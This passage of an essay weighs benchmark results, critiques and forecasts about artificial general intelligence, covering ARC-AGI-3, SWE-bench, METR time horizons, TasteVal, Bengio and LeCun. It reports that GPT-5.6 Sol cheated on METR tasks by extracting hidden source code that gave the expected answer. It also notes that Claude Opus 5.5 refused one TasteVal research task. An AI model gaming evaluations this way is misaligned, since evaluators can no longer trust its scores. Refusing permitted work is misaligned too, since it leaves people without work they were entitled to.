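ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games rather than its professional skill. It gives the system a series of small, abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. At launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both scores. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The difference of about 30 points between Astra's two scores shows how much can depend on the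 software around a model, so a system may fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to ordinary work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

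That is a very large gain in 13 months, but more than half of the projects still fall below a professional's standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it sets for employees.

### How benchmarks mislead

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue mathematically against AGI on the grounds that human life lacks stable patterns, also reject the evidence from benchmarks. One of their objections is contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train LLMs on much of the public web, where benchmark questions circulate. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could fill it in. This suggests that the models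 had seen the questions before, because a model can reason its way to a right answer but probably couldn't guess a wrong one it had never seen. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all circumstances.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public code repositories. A model solves a problem if its code passes the repository's own tests. The leading models scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected code that worked. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

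Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated what models could do. Contamination would inflate scores, but a test that rejects working code lowers them. OpenAI also chose problems that a model had trouble with, which were more likely to have faulty tests, so the 59.4% figure does not represent the whole benchmark. The audit gives good reason to distrust the scores, but it does not show that they were too high overall.

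Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, whose makers used private code to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro was also designed to be harder, so contamination explains only some of the difference.

They see a common cause in Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. AI companies advertise benchmark scores, so they have a reason to raise them by any means. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only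 the best result.

METR's time horizons are subject to the same pressure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models. Many of these were in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas in which companies were already training their models. One or two more successes would have lengthened a horizon considerably. Models can also cheat. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

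These benchmark flaws weaken the inference from a score to an ability, but they don't support the impossibility thesis, because a benchmark's flaws concern only that benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this, and they also accept that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to resist contamination.

### Problems that no training set could answer

Landgrebe and Smith do make a testable prediction. They expect that tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training will show that machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the small pieces of text that an LLM processes. Taken literally, the prediction was false when they made it, because almost any long message to a chatbot is a sequence nobody has written before. They presumably mean that machines will fail at problems whose solutions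 their training did not supply.

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the evaluation they describe, since ARC Prize scores systems on games it has not published. Models' scores rose from almost zero to most of the available marks in eight months. However, developers could have trained their models on similar games.

Open problems in mathematics are a cleaner test, because there is no known answer to leak. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question in topology, the study of shape. Two spaces are the same in a loose sense if one can be turned into the other by a transformation that is continuous in both directions, with no tearing or gluing. In a stricter sense, the transformation must also be smooth in both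 directions, without creases or corners. According to the conjecture, any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere in the loose sense also matches it in the strict one. John Milnor found exceptions in seven dimensions in 1956, but the four-dimensional case was still open. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

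None of the complaints about benchmarks applies here. The model could not have memorised the solution, because none existed, and an argument that only looked expert would not pass Lean's checks. Goodhart's law concerns proxies for a goal, but here the proof was the goal itself. The training data no doubt included a great deal of topology, and the model must have built on it, as a human mathematician would. One success does not show how often such systems fail. But Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines could not do this kind of thing, and one clear success is enough to cast doubt on that claim.

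They could reply that mathematics belongs with what they call "logic systems" rather than complex ones, because its rules are explicit and a valid proof stays valid. Their thesis is about open-ended environments, such as a conversation where the speakers' intentions keep shifting. On this view, a machine could settle every open question in topology and still be unable to run a small company.

The reply is consistent, but it narrows the thesis. The rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct but give very little help in finding one, which is why the conjecture stayed open for so long. If machines can make discoveries of that kind, the thesis no longer rules out their having a large part of what people ordinarily call intelligence. Much of science and engineering also has answers that someone can check.

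That leaves work in which the situation keeps changing and nobody can say in advance what a good result would be. The Remote Labor Index tests only part of this. A client's brief leaves a lot unsaid, and agents now satisfy it on about two projects in five, but each project ends on delivery, so no agent has to keep a client for ten years while the client's business changes. Current systems may well be poor at that, but Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires every future system to be poor at it too. Present failure is weak evidence of permanent failure. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, scores stayed under 1% for less than a year.

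## The limits of current methods and the claim that AGI is far off

To people who think AGI is possible but far off, Bengio replies that nobody can be sure "some trick on top of current methods" won't be enough, and that laws and treaties take years to put in place. He considers the second point more important.

The first reply is weak on its own, because someone could have said the same in 1960. It needs a reason to think the gap is now small, and Bengio offers his own surprise at recent progress. In his 2023 FAQ, he wrote that he used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years after ChatGPT and GPT-4. By "superhuman" he meant AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, which is close to AGI but not identical. He gave the new range as a 95% confidence interval, so he thought such AI would very probably arrive between 2028 and 2043. That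 is a confident range given how sharply he had just revised his forecast. The 2024 essay gives no range and recommends planning for both rapid progress and a stall.

The second reply assumes much less. A law comes too late if AGI arrives before anyone can enforce it, so when to start depends on the chance of an early arrival. Someone whose best guess is 2080 still has a reason to start working on laws now if they think there is a 10% chance of AGI within ten years. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, and a treaty between rival powers would probably take longer.

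One objection is that nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. In the FAQ, Bengio replies that a technology with 100 million users is well past that stage. He adds that some measures, such as licensing, audits and tests of what a system can do, don't depend on the system's design. He admits that regulating something nobody has seen involves dilemmas.

None of this would persuade someone who is certain that AGI is centuries away, because that person gives an early arrival no chance. But to justify that certainty, they would need to know that current methods lack something that nobody will soon supply.

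### GPT-4 plus AlphaGo

Bengio concedes that the dialogue systems of 2024 did not reason or plan as well as people and were often inconsistent. He says that many people also reason badly and make things up, but this adds little to his argument because he defines AGI by comparison with experts. More usefully, he suggests that the missing breakthrough would be to combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with AlphaGo's planning, since computers could already plan better than people in some settings.

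AlphaGo used one neural network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. A search program used both to look many moves ahead, and the system improved by playing against itself. The search worked because programmers had supplied the rules of Go, which give the exact result of every move. GPT-4 had some knowledge of almost everything, but it produced its answers token by token without this kind of search.

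In September 2024, two months after Bengio's essay, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model. A reasoning model is an LLM that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning on many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises. The training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way often try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

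Reasoning models partly fit Bengio's suggestion. Like AlphaGo, they learn from their own successes as well as from human examples, and they can spend more computation on harder problems. But they usually have no separate search program and no exact rules for what each step will lead to, so they have to evaluate their own progress as they generate text. They are closer to a "working hypothesis" in Bengio's FAQ, where he proposed, 15 months before o1, training existing generative AI for "system 2" abilities, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought.

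### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, six Apple researchers, including Bengio's brother Samy, questioned how much these models can reason (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave the models puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

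Reasoning models beat ordinary LLMs on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point their written reasoning got shorter, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web, and suggest that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

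Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote. It blamed the design of the experiments. Some of the River Crossing puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used had six or more pairs and a boat for three, which makes them impossible to solve. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Lawsen also pointed out that a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, or roughly 330,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and the models could write at most 64,000. In a small number of trials, Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, and several models got the 15-disk puzzle right most of the time.

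Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers from a revised version but kept their main claim. The models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the length limit, and on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen's point about length therefore doesn't explain the remaining failures.

A small, constant error rate might explain many of the failures. A solver who gets each move right 99% of the time will finish 31 moves without a mistake about 73% of the time, but 255 moves less than 8% of the time. That would look like a collapse even if the solver understood the method perfectly, and it would explain why supplying the method didn't help. It does not explain the failures on an 11-move River Crossing, which are better evidence that these models planned badly.

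Shojaee and colleagues want to test reasoning, so they object to letting models write programs. Bengio's definition allows it because he asks only what a system can achieve. The models in the study also date from early 2025 or before. Their successors complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and an OpenAI model has disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on the river-crossing puzzle probably came from a weakness of the models tested, not a limit of the whole method.

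### LeCun's case that LLMs are a dead end

Yann LeCun could accept all of these successes. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do very well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, as the Chinese site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argued that most information about the real world is much harder to predict, so LLMs will not produce the next breakthrough.

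He supports this with a calculation, which 凤凰网 sets out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Developers train a large LLM on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes up about three bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

- **Text:** 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes (60 for 20 trillion tokens).
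- **Vision:** 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

A small child has taken in roughly 100 terabytes of data by eye, about as much as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from them. What we see is nearly identical from one moment to the next, while a page of a textbook may condense years of work. People who are blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence, though hardly any of those 115 terabytes reach them. LeCun could answer that they still learn by touching things and moving around. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he accepted that language is more compressed than vision. But he thinks vision's redundancy helps, because a system that learns by predicting missing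 parts can find more structure in data that repeats itself.

His figures have also changed. In the 2024 interview he put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second and the model's training text at 20 terabytes, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. The child's advantage has since almost disappeared, but his conclusion is the same, so the calculation probably illustrates his view more than it supports it.

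The basis is his belief that intelligence needs a "world model", which predicts what will happen next if the system takes a given action:

predicted next state = f(current state, action)

A system with a good world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal. AlphaGo does this with the rules of Go, so LeCun and Bengio largely agree about what the LLMs of 2024 lacked. LeCun wants machines to learn the equivalent rules for the physical world from video. He argues that predicting every pixel is hopeless because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. His systems predict a more abstract description that omits such details.

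His main evidence that LLMs don't have a world model comes from robotics. He said in 2024 that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can load a dishwasher at the first attempt, but that no machine could learn either task so easily. He also said that cats and dogs, which have no language, understand the physical world much better than any LLM.

Bengio's definition excludes physical tasks, so the lack of household robots does not count against AGI as he defines it. He also expects an AI with the skills of a robotics researcher to speed up progress on robots. These points answer LeCun's examples but not his diagnosis, because a system that cannot foresee the consequences of actions would also do badly at much intellectual work, such as designing an experiment.

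A better answer is that developers no longer rely on text alone. Leading models also take in images and sound, though LeCun called such additions "hacks" in 2024 because the models of the time had not learned from video. More importantly, reinforcement learning gives a model the results of its own attempts. If the model writes a program that crashes, it gets information about its own action that it could not have read anywhere. LeCun's calculation leaves this out because it covers only the first stage of training.

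LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible but doubts the current route to it. Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) reports that he wants "a completely different approach". LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue it, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, puts his new company's first funding round at about $1 billion. Even if he is right about LLMs, AGI need not be far off, because his own approach might work quickly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took a view much closer to Bengio's "trick" at the same Davos meeting, in January 2026, when he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". He listed continual learning and better long-term memory among the gaps.

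### AI systems that do AI research

People may not have to find the missing pieces themselves, because LLMs might help to invent AGI even if they could never become AGI. Bengio points out that an AI matching the best AI researchers could be run as many copies. He is discussing superintelligence, but the point also bears on the claim that AGI is far off, since the copies could work on whatever current methods lack, including the world models that LeCun wants. LeCun's concession about coding and mathematics is relevant because AI research consists largely of both.

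The copies would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. How fast they made progress would depend heavily on how much they learned from each experiment, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure roughly that. They wrote eight open-ended problems typical of AI development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. The main measure is

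compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the AI needs

to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. OpenAI's o1 had scored 0.07. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

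Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, which requires a narrow form of the foresight that LeCun considers missing. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from simply guessing that the last score will repeat and the lowest error that random variation allows. These models therefore have partial foresight, but the test covered computer experiments, not physical objects.

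Several findings make the headline result less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating, so the recent gain is mostly in how quickly models reach a good result. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no idea with a component new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either, so the reason may lie more in the 40-hour tasks than in AI.

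The test leaves out experiments on thousands of chips, projects that many people have to coordinate, and the choice of problem, which is a large part of a researcher's skill. Evidence on choosing problems is less favourable to AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The AI proposals fell well short, more in their concrete methods than in their general direction. But *IdeaTaste* gives higher scores to proposals that agree with human researchers, so a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

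Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing model of AI progress to show how much could depend on these gaps. This moves the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that the skill they measured grows just as fast in the much larger projects of leading companies.

### Forecasts of AGI

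Current forecasts differ by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date for a broader milestone was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

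The definitions explain some of the gap. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The institute asked about AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that AI is slow to master could delay the date by years. This standard is closer to Bengio's AGI than Legg's is, though somewhat stricter, because Bengio's "basically any" allows exceptions. The institute also asked people to assume that the milestone would arrive this century, which led anyone who thinks it may take longer to give an earlier date than they otherwise would.

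But different definitions of AGI don't explain all of the disagreement. Hassabis's standard is also very demanding, since he wants every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, and by October he expected it within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'*. He and the institute's panel therefore disagree about the speed of progress. Hassabis runs a company trying to build AGI, which gives him better information and a motive for optimism.

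Recent progress in AI has been closer to the faster forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts did so by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but even he predicted that models would score only 32% on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

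These were short-range predictions about measures such as test scores and revenue, and a forecaster can underestimate both and still be right that the last professions won't be automated until 2047. But the superforecasters' poor record on AI is a reason to give their later dates less weight. If the milestone comes this century, a median of 2047 also means a 50% chance that it comes earlier, and Bengio's argument about slow lawmaking requires a far lower probability than that.
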